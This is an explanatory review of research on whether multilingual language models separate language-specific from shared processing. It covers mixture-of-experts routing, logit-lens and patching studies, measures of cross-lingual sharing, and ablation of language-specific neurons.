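# Language-specific and language-agnostic processing in large language models: the evidence for separate parameters

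## What does it mean to separate language-specific from language-agnostic processing?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Most current models do this in dozens of languages with a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers train them on a mix of languages without assigning particular weights to particular languages. Researchers have nevertheless reported that some components of the trained models work mostly on one language or a few, while others work in much the same way whatever the language. They call the first kind *language-specific* and the second *language-agnostic* or *shared*.

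If language-specific and language-agnostic processing used cleanly separated parameters, engineers could improve a model's Bengali without disturbing its mathematics. Shared components would also help explain cross-lingual transfer, in which a model uses a skill or fact in one language that it learned mostly in another.

Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) make the strong claim in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* that language models have "a parametric separation of functions between multilingual and language-agnostic (abstract) processing", meaning that largely different weights do the two kinds of work. They write that the separation is most visible in mixture-of-experts models, a design explained below. Their paper is about removing the experts that a model does not need for translation, and it treats the separation as a premise. The works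 they cite for it measured different things. One concerns a representation space common to languages, computer code and other inputs, another concerns subnetworks specialised by language, and a third concerns the merging of separately trained models. Whether these amount to one finding depends on what "separation" means.

### Inside the network

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The running example here is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Qwen Team at Alibaba. According to the team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), its vocabulary has 151,669 tokens and its training text covers 119 languages and dialects. The model turns each token into a vector, the *hidden state*, and passes it through 48 layers, each of which adds to it. The vector has 2,048 numbers, according to *Function Over Form* (2026), which uses the same design.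 After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens: for each token it takes a weighted average of vectors computed from that token and the earlier ones, with larger weights for those that match what the current token "queries". The feed-forward block then works on each token by itself. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, write its usual form as

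FFN(x) = (SiLU(x W_gate) ⊙ x W_up) W_down

Here x is the incoming vector, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The expression in brackets gives one number for each *neuron*. Neuron k's columns in W_gate and W_up determine how strongly it responds to x. The neuron then multiplies its row of W_down by that response and adds the result to the hidden state.

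Zhao and colleagues use "neuron" to mean any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention layers, so their percentages of language-specific neurons are not directly comparable with those from papers that count only feed-forward units.

### A mixture-of-experts layer

A *dense* model uses all its weights for every token. A *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, the *experts*, and adds a *router* that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in every layer and uses 8 at a time. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, set out the computation, which for this model runs as follows:

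1. The router multiplies the hidden state h by a learned matrix W. The product, g = Wh, contains 128 scores, one per expert.
2. It keeps the eight highest scores. The other 120 experts do nothing for this token.
3. A softmax function turns the eight scores into positive weights α that sum to one.
4. Each chosen expert f processes h, and the layer outputs the weighted sum Σ αᵢ fᵢ(h).

None of these steps takes language as an input. The router uses a vector to choose experts separately for every token in every layer. If Bengali text goes to different experts from English text, that is because Bengali hidden states differ from English ones in directions that affect the scores computed with W.

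According to Qwen, the model has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token. *Function Over Form* reports 768 neurons per expert, which works out to about 4.7 million weights each. With 128 experts in each of 48 layers, the experts hold roughly 29 billion of the parameters. The remaining 1.5 billion are mainly attention weights and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Attention runs for every token in every language, so a record of the router's choices can't show whether attention also contains language-specific parts.

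The separation looks clearer in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models largely because the router either selects an expert or doesn't, which gives researchers a convenient record of which experts are used. In a dense model, nearly every neuron responds a little to nearly everything, so a researcher has to decide how much response counts as use.

The choice is still coarse, since each expert contains many neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the hidden state, which is the router's weight for its expert times the neuron's response times the length of its output vector. They then took the top 6.25 percent of neurons for each of several kinds of text, including code, medicine and Chinese. The sets overlapped by 58 to 74 percent for two samples of the same kind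 of text, and by 15 to 24 percent for different kinds. Yet the neurons for one kind of text were spread over experts that also contained neurons for other kinds. An expert that handles five languages may therefore have separate neurons for each, and counting experts would not detect that separation.

Training also pushes on the router from outside. Left alone, a router tends to favour a few experts, which then receive most of the updates and improve further, while the rest go to waste. Developers therefore add a *load-balancing loss*, a penalty for uneven use. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give it as

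LBL = N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ the average probability that the router assigns to it. With 128 experts and 8 choices per token, perfectly even use gives a value of 8. If the same eight experts took every token with all the probability, the value would be 128.

The effect of this penalty depends on which text the developers compute it over. Many training frameworks compute it over a handful of passages at a time. If those passages are all computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code evenly over all experts, which works against specialisation. Qiu and colleagues computed it over a much larger and more varied batch, and experts with clear preferences for code or mathematics appeared. They studied domains rather than languages, but a small batch that is all Swahili should likewise push the router to spread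 Swahili evenly over all experts. The Qwen Team adopted the large-batch version for Qwen3 with the stated aim of encouraging specialisation, so the model used as the example here and in several of the studies was trained in a way that favours specialisation.

### The three-stage picture

Most work on the subject starts from a common hypothesis about which layers contain the two kinds of component. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes three stages in which the model maps the input language into a shared concept space, processes the concepts there, and maps the result to the output language. On this view, language-specific components should cluster in the first and last layers and shared ones in between. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) applies the scheme to a 24-layer model, with layers 0 to 9 as the bottom block, 10 to 15 as the middle and 16 to 23 as the top.

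Zhao and colleagues described an early version of this separation. They gave models questions in languages other than English, converted the hidden state at every layer into the nearest vocabulary tokens, and counted how many were English. The tokens were mostly non-English in the early layers and mostly English in the middle layers, then returned to the language of the question in the last layers. They proposed that models reason in English in the middle layers. Others suggest more cautiously that the middle layers work with concepts, which lie closer to English words because English dominates the training text. Both interpretations predict language-specific components in the early and late layers and shared components in the middle.

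The stages are less cleanly separated than the scheme suggests. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took hidden states from translations that a model did well and copied them, one layer at a time, into runs where it did badly. In a 34-layer version of Google's Gemma 3, a general push towards English took effect at layers 15 and 16, the content of the sentence at layer 17, and the choice of a specific non-English output language only at layer 24.

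Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, dispute the division of layers into language-specific and language-agnostic ones. They averaged the hidden states of sentences separately for Portuguese, Spanish and French in Llama 3.2 1B, a small 16-layer model from Meta. At each of the first, eighth and last layers, at least 98 percent of sentences were closest to the average for their own language.

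That result fits better with a middle stage that does shared work on vectors that still carry a language label. It is hard to explain if the middle stage has lost all trace of the language. A model that has to answer in Portuguese must keep that information somewhere until the final layers. The question is then which weights respond to the label, and hidden states alone are not enough to determine that.

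### Sharing, separation and independence

"Separation" can refer to at least three claims, and evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another.

The weakest claim, *shared representations*, is that sentences with the same meaning in different languages produce similar hidden states, at least in some layers. Researchers test it by comparing the hidden-state vectors.

*Parametric separation* is the claim that language-specific and language-agnostic processing use largely different weights. The evidence comes from recording which neurons respond, or which experts the router picks, for text in each language. This use is a matter of degree, so whether a neuron or expert counts as language-specific depends on a threshold. Chen and colleagues, for instance, call an expert exclusive to a language when that language accounts for more than a chosen share of the expert's use.

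*Functional independence*, the strongest sense of separation, means that researchers can change or remove one set of weights and leave the other's function intact. Only an intervention can test this, usually *ablation*, or masking, in which researchers switch components off and observe what the model can no longer do. In an MoE model, this takes one line of code that replaces an expert's score with a huge negative number so that the router never picks it.

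A model can share representations across languages without having separate parameters for each language. Suppose an early layer multiplies the vectors for *dog* and *chien* by the same matrix M. The results are identical if M(v_dog − v_chien) = 0. A single matrix can meet this condition for thousands of word pairs if the differences between the English and French vectors lie along a few common directions. Every entry of the matrix can help process both languages, in which case no weight is specific to either one.

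Models can also form similar representations without sharing weights. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, studied small models that were each trained on a single language and shared no weights or vocabulary. They fitted a single rotation between the hidden states of two such models. Averaged over 36 language pairs, a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other model was its correct translation 88.7 percent of the time with the rotation and 0.2 percent without it. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, had already aligned separately trained BERT models, an older type, in a similar way. Separately trained models do differ from a multilingual model in needing this rotation, since all languages in a multilingual model use the same coordinates. Still, the geometry of hidden states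 seems to depend heavily on what the text is about, and it is weak evidence of how a model divides its weights.

Separate parameters also don't guarantee functional independence. A neuron that responds mostly to Japanese may also do something small but necessary for Chinese, or it may have a near-duplicate elsewhere, so that switching it off changes nothing. A convincing ablation must therefore reduce performance in the target language without reducing it in other languages. Zhao and colleagues use a criterion of this kind, requiring that performance in English hold.

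If the three-stage picture is right, the stages run in sequence, so damage to the components that process Bengali input will also ruin the model's arithmetic *in Bengali*, even if the weights that do arithmetic are untouched. We can only tell that those weights still work by testing the model's arithmetic in other languages.

### Language against language, language against task

Martin and colleagues' contrast between "multilingual" and "abstract" also conflates two distinctions. One is whether a component serves text in a single language or in all of them. The other is whether it handles language as such or carries out a task such as mathematics. A component's place in one distinction doesn't determine its place in the other, as these invented examples show.

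| | Serves one language or a few | Serves all languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Language skill** | Building Bengali verb endings | Tracking singular and plural |
| **Task skill** | Recalling a law from Japanese text only | Adding two numbers |

The top-right cell also contains examples, although the three-stage picture draws attention to the top-left and bottom-right ones. When Martin and colleagues identified the experts that matter for translation, the sets for different languages overlapped heavily.

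Finding language-specific parts requires varying the language while holding the meaning fixed, whereas finding task parts requires varying the subject while holding the language fixed. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does both. It compares the routing of the same sentences in English and in other languages, then compares the routing of mathematical or medical text with that of general text, all in English. It defines "multilingual experts" as those the model uses much more for at least one non-English language than for English, and "task experts" as those it uses much more for mathematics or medicine than for general text. The two groups do not overlap, but an expert for grammar common to all languages would fall into neither, so this result leaves open how the model handles the linguistic work that languages share.

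### The test sets

These experiments need the same material in many languages, and four collections are used repeatedly. FLORES-200, which *No Language Left Behind* (2022) introduced, contains 3,001 sentences from English-language Wikimedia projects, translated by professionals into more than 200 languages. Belebele contains reading questions about FLORES passages, each with four answer options. MGSM contains 250 mathematical word problems in each language. Global-MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and Bandarkar and colleagues use its medical portion.

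*Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) cites work that found systematic problems in the versions of FLORES, now continued as FLORES+, for four African languages. Belebele reuses FLORES text, so the two cannot independently confirm each other. Bandarkar and colleagues treat both as tests of language itself, and MGSM and Global-MMLU as tests of whether a skill carries over. But an MGSM score in Bengali depends on reading Bengali as well as on arithmetic, so a low score alone does not show which was the problem.

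## Do the middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages?

The middle layers largely do represent meaning in a form shared across languages, at least for common words and short sentences in languages with plenty of training text. Translations of a sentence produce similar hidden states in these layers, and researchers can move a concept from a run in one language into a run in another and get the model to output the right word. It is less clear whether this shared form is simply English, and the usual measures of how much a model shares across languages give conflicting results.

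### The logit lens

A model makes its prediction by multiplying the last hidden state h by an output matrix U. Each row of U belongs to one token in the vocabulary, so the product Uh contains one score per token (a *logit*), and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can do this multiplication early, say at layer 50 of 80, and see which tokens score highest. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers left the hidden state unchanged. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist described this method and called it the *logit lens*. Zhao and colleagues used this kind of decoding to get the English tokens they counted in the middle layers.

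In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the lens to test the popular belief that language models translate everything into English, process it there and translate the answer back. They chose Llama 2, a family of models from Meta whose training text was nearly 90 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. Many tokens are common in several languages, such as "an" in English, French and German, so they looked for words that clearly belong to one language. They found 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have a single-token English translation. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then the French word *fleur*, so that the only sensible next token was 花 ("flower").

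In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the predictions were close to random up to layer 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the lens gave the English word "flower" a higher probability than its Chinese equivalent, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became the more probable of the two only in the last ten layers. A fill-in-the-blank task gave the same pattern. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

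Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that Llama 2 translates into English, because the lens detects only the part of the hidden state h that lines up with the token vectors, which are the rows of U. They measured how well hidden states line up with these vectors, on a scale where the token vectors themselves average 100 percent. This alignment stayed around 20 percent until layer 70 and then rose to 30 percent. Much of what a middle layer encodes is therefore not directly related to the next token, and the lens does not detect it.

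They preferred the more cautious interpretation, that the middle layers encode concepts that merely lie closest to English words. A toy calculation shows how this could produce the same readings. Suppose h is one unit of a FLOWER direction and has no language component. If the row of U for "flower" has a component of 9 along that direction and the row for 花 has 6, the scores are 9 and 6, and the softmax makes "flower" about 20 times as likely as 花. The lens then shows an English word even though h contains nothing specific to English.

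### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extended the idea beyond single words and beyond human languages. They proposed that a model places inputs with similar meanings close together whether they arrive as English, Chinese, computer code or pictures. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience about how the brain combines information from the different senses. For languages, the hypothesis predicts that a sentence is closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence in the same foreign language:

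sim(h(s), h(translation of s)) > sim(h(s), h(unrelated sentence))

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs through four models and, at each layer, subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs from the similarity of translations. Translations were more similar than mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This was true of Llama 2 and Llama 3, of Baichuan-2, which learned mostly from Chinese, and of BLOOM, which learned from a fairly even mix of languages.

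The lens readings, in contrast, depended on the training text. When Llama 3 processed Chinese, the English version of the next word outscored the Chinese one from layer 17 until layer 31. In Baichuan-2, the middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens even when the text was English. In BLOOM no language dominated, and the tokens nearest to its middle-layer states were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. BLOOM still gives translations similar internal states, which is hard to explain if sharing consists of translating into a dominant language, since the lens shows no such language in its middle layers.

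Arithmetic gave similar results. The hidden state for "5+3" was closer to that for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value. To check that the model uses the shared space, Wu and colleagues altered its hidden states. On sums such as "4=1+", they shifted the hidden state away from the English word "three" and towards "two". At the best strength, the model wrote "2" and then added "+1" to make the sum correct in over 90 percent of cases. They also added the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" while the model processed Spanish and Chinese text. This changed the tone of the continuation about as well as using the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words did.

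### Moving a concept from one translation to another

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, asked whether a concept and its output language can vary independently inside the model. They used *activation patching*, the technique with which Qian and Scherrer copied hidden states between good and bad translations. The main experiment, on the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, uses two prompts. A *source* prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and a *target* prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. Each starts with five worked examples. The procedure is as follows:

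1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the hidden state of the last token after some layer j.
2. Run the model on the target prompt as far as layer j.
3. Replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Record the probabilities of "book" and "lemon" in Italian and in Chinese.
5. Repeat for every layer and for 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer at which the state was copied | Word the model then favoured |
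| --- | --- |
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying the saved state at layers 12 to 16 changed the output language but not the concept, because by that depth it already specified Italian but not yet the concept "book". The later layers then used attention to get the concept from the French word for "lemon" earlier in the target prompt.

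Two accounts fit this result. Concept and language could be separate parts of the hidden state, h = z_concept + z_language, so the model would need one routine per output language to find the right word. Or the representation of a concept could be inseparable from its input language, so the model would need a routine for every ordered pair of languages. For ten languages, the first account requires 10 routines and the second requires 90.

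To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues patched an average. They took five prompts that all translate "book", with five different input languages and five different output languages, and averaged the hidden states at the last token of the word for "book". They then copied the average over the French word for "lemon", from layer j onwards. If concept and language are separate, the average is

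(1/5) Σ hᵢ = z_BOOK + (1/5) Σ z_languageᵢ

so the concept survives and only the language parts blur together. If they are inseparable, the average is a muddle of five different things and the translation should get worse. In fact the model produced the Chinese word for "book", with a higher probability than when the patch came from a single language pair. Averaging over prompts that all used the same language pair gave no such gain. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B, showed the same improvement from mixing languages.

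Part of that improvement occurs because averaging across languages removes ambiguity in the input word, not because the model gets better at translating. *When Meanings Meet* repeated the experiment on a larger set of nouns, and native speakers checked the output. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model translated it as "avocado" without the patch and "attorney" with it, since most other languages in the average use different words for the two. Similarly, the model copied French *tour* as "tour" without the patch and wrote "tower" with it. The main inference still stands, because an incoherent average could not pick out the right meaning.

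The order in which language and concept appear is less general than the table suggests. Dumas and colleagues cite work on factual recall that found the opposite order, and in Qian and Scherrer's study of Gemma 3, the choice of a specific non-English language came well after the content. The experiment also used only simple concepts, and none like *Waldeinsamkeit*, the German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods.

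### Opposites in three languages

Patching moves whole hidden states, so it shows little about the steps in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the steps of one small computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the feed-forward blocks using 30 million units called *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and a feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a request for an opposite. The researchers then traced which features raise or lower the activity of others.

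The model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. All three traces contained multilingual features, meaning features that respond in many languages, for smallness and for opposites. These led to multilingual features for saying "large". Other features tracked the language of the prompt, for instance by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text, and determined the language of the answer.

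Lindsey and colleagues then swapped each part in Claude itself. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot". When they replaced the features that detect the language, the answer changed language but kept its meaning.

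To test how widely Haiku shares features across languages, researchers ran paragraphs and their translations through the model. They then divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. This overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for language pairs that include Chinese.

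This is a case study, and its method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The traces also leave out how the model directs its attention, which the step from "opposite" to "large" partly depended on. The swaps are better evidence than the traces because they changed the real model and measured its output. But the synonym swap worked only at about four times the features' normal strength, far from how the model usually runs.

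### How early sharing appears

*When Meanings Meet* applied concept patching to 26 snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for mostly European languages, taken during its training on four trillion tokens. From early in training, translations made with patches averaged over other languages were about as accurate as ordinary translations, or more so, for most language pairs. This suggests that the model did not begin with a separate store of concepts for each language and merge them later, since the patches should then have failed in the early snapshots.

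The link from the shared concepts to each language's words developed more slowly. Patching helped most with output in English, less with Chinese and least with Russian, matching the order of their shares of the training text. The input language made much less difference, as expected, because the patch bypasses the layers that process the input.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) found that sharing can appear abruptly. In the 1.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, two measures of sharing jumped together between training steps 10,000 and 100,000. There was no such jump in the 560-million-parameter version, although the similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B shares strongly. This finding is compatible with the EuroLLM study, because a jump early in EuroLLM's training could have come before the first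 of the study's 26 snapshots, which average one per 150 billion tokens over four trillion tokens of training.

### English or an abstract space?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that the shared space is centred on English. They had each of four large models write 720 sentences and checked, for each word, whether its English equivalent appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, the share of words whose equivalent appeared ranged from 41 percent in Aya 23, a model for 23 languages, to 71 percent in Gemma 2, which officially covers only English. English equivalents appeared often for nouns and verbs, but rarely for words like "the" and "of" in the two models that relied on English least.

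Their second argument comes from steering the models towards a topic by adding a vector, such as the difference between the hidden states for "love" and "hate", to the hidden state. Vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They reason that the source language should make no difference if the models represent meaning in a language-neutral space.

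The lens result fits the toy calculation above equally well, since an abstract state would also decode as English if English word vectors lay closest to it. The steering result is harder to reconcile with an abstract state. It may be that a vector computed from a few sentences is a noisy estimate of a concept, and the English estimate is the least noisy because the models learned mostly from English. The averages of Dumas and colleagues worked better than single language pairs, which suggests that such noise matters. Wu and colleagues also found no clear advantage for English when they steered the tone of a text.

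Changing the training text is a cleaner test, because a model can't develop an English space without English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent of the text. They trained one more on the other four languages alone. They extracted features with the same kind of second network that Lindsey and colleagues used, and scored each feature by how evenly it responds across languages:

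H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

where pₗ is the share of the feature's activity that falls in language l. The score is zero for a feature that responds to a single language and highest for one that responds equally to all. In the 12-layer models it was low in the first layers, highest in the middle and lower again at the end. The model without English had the same curve, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. The 4-layer models had no such peak, so the pattern seems to need some depth, but it doesn't need English. English still had a pull when it was present. The overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77 to 84 percent as the English share of the text grew.

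Experiments with Japanese also show that the language seen through the lens depends on training. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) found only English in the middle layers of Llama 2, but both Japanese and English in Swallow, an English-centred model with further training on Japanese, and in LLM-jp, which was trained on a balanced mix of the two languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) decoded mostly Japanese tokens, from the early layers on, in a model trained to reason in Japanese, but many Chinese tokens in Qwen3.

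*When Meanings Meet* tests more directly whether the shared space is English. It compares the averages, which excluded English, with patches from prompts that merely copied an English word. The English patches should work best if the shared space is English. They did early in training when the output language was also English, but for Chinese and Russian output, the averages did as well or better throughout training.

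These results favour an abstract space biased towards the dominant training language, close to what Wendler and colleagues proposed in 2024. Part of the bias seems to lie in how the model produces words. Lindsey and colleagues found that the multilingual features for "large" connected more strongly to English words than to French or Chinese ones, and they describe English as the default output. The push towards English that Qian and Scherrer located in Gemma 3 is also visible through the lens. When the model translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from about 1 percent at layer 16 to 47 percent at layer 22, then fell to 3 percent by the final layer.

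Abstract representations can still be influenced by particular languages. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models that had learned English and one other language with models that had learned only English. Across 32 comparisons, the second language shifted the positions of English concepts by more than those positions differ between English-only models. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that Japanese and Korean sentences remained partly separate from the other languages in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B.

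Two further experiments would better distinguish whether the middle layers use English words or abstract concepts. The first relies on the English word "spring", which can mean a season or a coil, while French has separate words for these, *printemps* and *ressort*. A model translating from French to Chinese should sometimes confuse the two meanings if it goes through the English word, but not if it goes through the concept. In the second, researchers could remove from the middle layers whatever distinguishes English words from words of other languages. Translation into Chinese would then fail if it depended on English words, but should still work if it used abstract concepts.

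### Four measures that disagree

Holmström and colleagues applied four published measures of how much a model shares across languages to 21 models from five families, using 1,012 FLORES sentences in ten languages. To check which measure correlates with cross-lingual transfer, they trained each model further on English examples of five tasks, such as reading comprehension and topic classification, and tested it on the same tasks in other languages.

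| Measure | What it compares | Rank correlation with transfer | p-value within model families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | Whether sentences that lie close together in one language also do so in another | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| ANC | Whether each entry of the hidden state rises and falls over the same sentences in both languages | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| GMM dominance | Whether a token fits another language's cluster better than its own | 0.52 | 0.056 |
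| ILO | Whether a token's five nearest neighbours include tokens from other languages | 0.90 | 0.014 |

The measures conflict badly on XGLM, a model for 30 languages. Its 4.5-billion-parameter version scores 0.03 on GMM dominance, the same as OPT, which learned almost entirely from English. On ILO it scores 0.44, slightly more than the largest BLOOM model in the comparison. Its transfer score is much closer to BLOOM's than to OPT's, so ILO appears to be right in this case.

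Holmström and colleagues trace the disagreement to *anisotropy*, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of the same vector of length 10 and an individual vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Two states whose individual vectors are also at right angles to each other then have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99. In the models they examined in detail, random pairs of hidden states had average similarities between 0.86 and 0.99. High raw similarity between translations is therefore very weak evidence of shared meaning, so it matters that the semantic hub experiments subtract the similarity of mismatched pairs.

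GMM dominance fails because it discards the directions in which languages differ before measuring whether they have merged. It keeps only the directions that account for 98 percent of the variation, which in Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models leaves two dimensions out of a thousand or more. At the layers where the measure indicates strong sharing, a simple classifier using those two dimensions identified the language no better than chance, but in the discarded directions it was right 96 to 99 percent of the time. This agrees with Martins and Dunn, who found that sentences stay closest to the average for their own language even in the middle of the network.

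ILO is computed on the full hidden state, and subtracting the vector common to all states changed its values by only 0.003 on average. Its Spearman correlation with transfer was 0.90, or 0.84 after the researchers controlled for model size, and was significant on each of the five tasks. ILO was also the only measure whose correlation held when models were compared only with others of the same family. ANC's correlation is nearly as strong overall, but it comes from differences between families, which vary in design, training text and much else.

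The 0.90 correlation covers models from only five families, and it drops to 0.78 without OPT. All ten languages are well represented in training text, so the result doesn't show whether ILO works for less represented languages such as Bengali or Swahili. ILO is also similar in form to what it predicts, since a model that learns a task from English examples can apply it to French more easily when French tokens lie among English ones.

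### From hidden states to weights

Similar hidden states somewhat constrain how a model uses its weights. If French and Chinese versions of a text produced identical states in the middle layers, the same neurons would respond to both and the router would pick the same experts.

But high similarity between hidden states is compatible with separate experts as well as shared ones, because a small difference can be enough to change the router's choice. In the example of the narrow cone, suppose the individual parts of a French and a Chinese hidden state encode only the language. Their similarity is still 0.99. If the router's weights for two experts differ only along the direction that separates French from Chinese, the router will send the French token to one expert and the Chinese token to the other.

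Patching also doesn't show whether languages share parameters, because it overwrites hidden states and leaves the weights unchanged. Dumas and colleagues' results imply that the later layers can turn one concept into a word in any of several languages. Separate neurons for each language could do this, or the same neurons could combine the concept with the language. Even a shared feature in Claude need not be a shared neuron, because features belong to the second network and one feature can represent a pattern across many of Claude's neurons.

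*The Same but Different* compares the internal circuits that models use for grammar in English and Chinese. It reports evidence that models use the same circuit for a grammatical process when both languages share it.

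## How are language-specific and shared neurons found?

Researchers look for language-specific weights by examining individual neurons. Some compare how each neuron responds to text in different languages, and others estimate how much a layer's output would change if the neuron were removed. Switching off the neurons that either approach identifies, about 1 percent of the model's total or fewer, can badly damage its ability in a language, while switching off the same number at random has almost no effect. The methods agree much less on which neurons to label as language-specific, and some well-known results depend on the cutoff researchers chose between specific and shared neurons.

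### Language activation probability entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a measure that later work still uses as a baseline, *language activation probability entropy* (LAPE). It ranks feed-forward neurons by how unevenly they are active across languages:

1. Run Wikipedia text through the model, about 100 million tokens per language. For each neuron and each language k, record the fraction of tokens pₖ on which the neuron is active, meaning that the output of its activation function is above zero.
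2. Divide each pₖ by the sum over all languages, so that the results qₖ add up to one.
3. Compute the entropy, LAPE = −Σ qₖ log qₖ, the formula that Harrasse and colleagues applied to features. A low value again means a preference for few languages.
4. Select the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that are rarely active in any language. To qualify, a neuron needs at least one pₖ above the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which is 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.
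5. Label each selected neuron as specific to every language in which its pₖ exceeds that second threshold.

Some invented neurons in a model with four languages show how the measure behaves.

| Neuron | Activation probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active mostly for one language | 0.8, 0.05, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Active for all four | 0.5, 0.5, 0.45, 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Rarely active | 0.008, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0005 | 0.71 |
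| Active for two | 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.69 |

The probabilities in the first row add up to one, so step 2 leaves them unchanged. Those in the second row add up to two, so step 2 halves them to 0.25, 0.25, 0.225 and 0.275. Their entropy is close to log 4 (about 1.39), the maximum for four languages.

The rarely active neuron has the same entropy as the first one because step 2 discards the overall level of activity, which is why LAPE needs its second threshold. The neuron that is active for two languages has a slightly lower entropy than the one active mostly for one. A neuron with low entropy may therefore serve more than one language, and Tang and colleagues describe their neurons as preferring one or two languages.

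The 1 percent is a chosen setting, so the method would select that share of neurons in any model. The method can show how the selected neurons are divided among languages and layers, and what they do. In Llama 2 70B, it selected about 23,000 neurons and gave them about 34,500 language labels, an average of one and a half each. English got only 836 labels, while each of the other six languages got between 4,980 and 6,154. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model needs few neurons specifically for English because English dominates its training.

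### Switching the neurons off

To test the labels, Tang and colleagues set the activations of one language's neurons to zero and measured the change in *perplexity*. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. It rose most in the language whose neurons they had switched off. Selecting neurons by average activation instead of activation probability separated the languages less well, and switching off Indonesian neurons also impaired the model's Spanish.

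Llama 2 70B then answered open-ended questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the scores for four of the six languages tested.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
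| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Each language's score fell most when its own neurons were switched off, but French answers scored almost as low without the Spanish neurons (2.57) as without the French ones (2.50). Switching off the Chinese or Japanese neurons also affected the other language, and the two languages shared about a quarter of their neurons. Even though Chinese and French are unrelated, switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the French score by 0.63 points. These results fit a partial separation between groups of languages better than a complete separation between individual languages. Later studies have tested more strictly whether LAPE neurons serve only one language.

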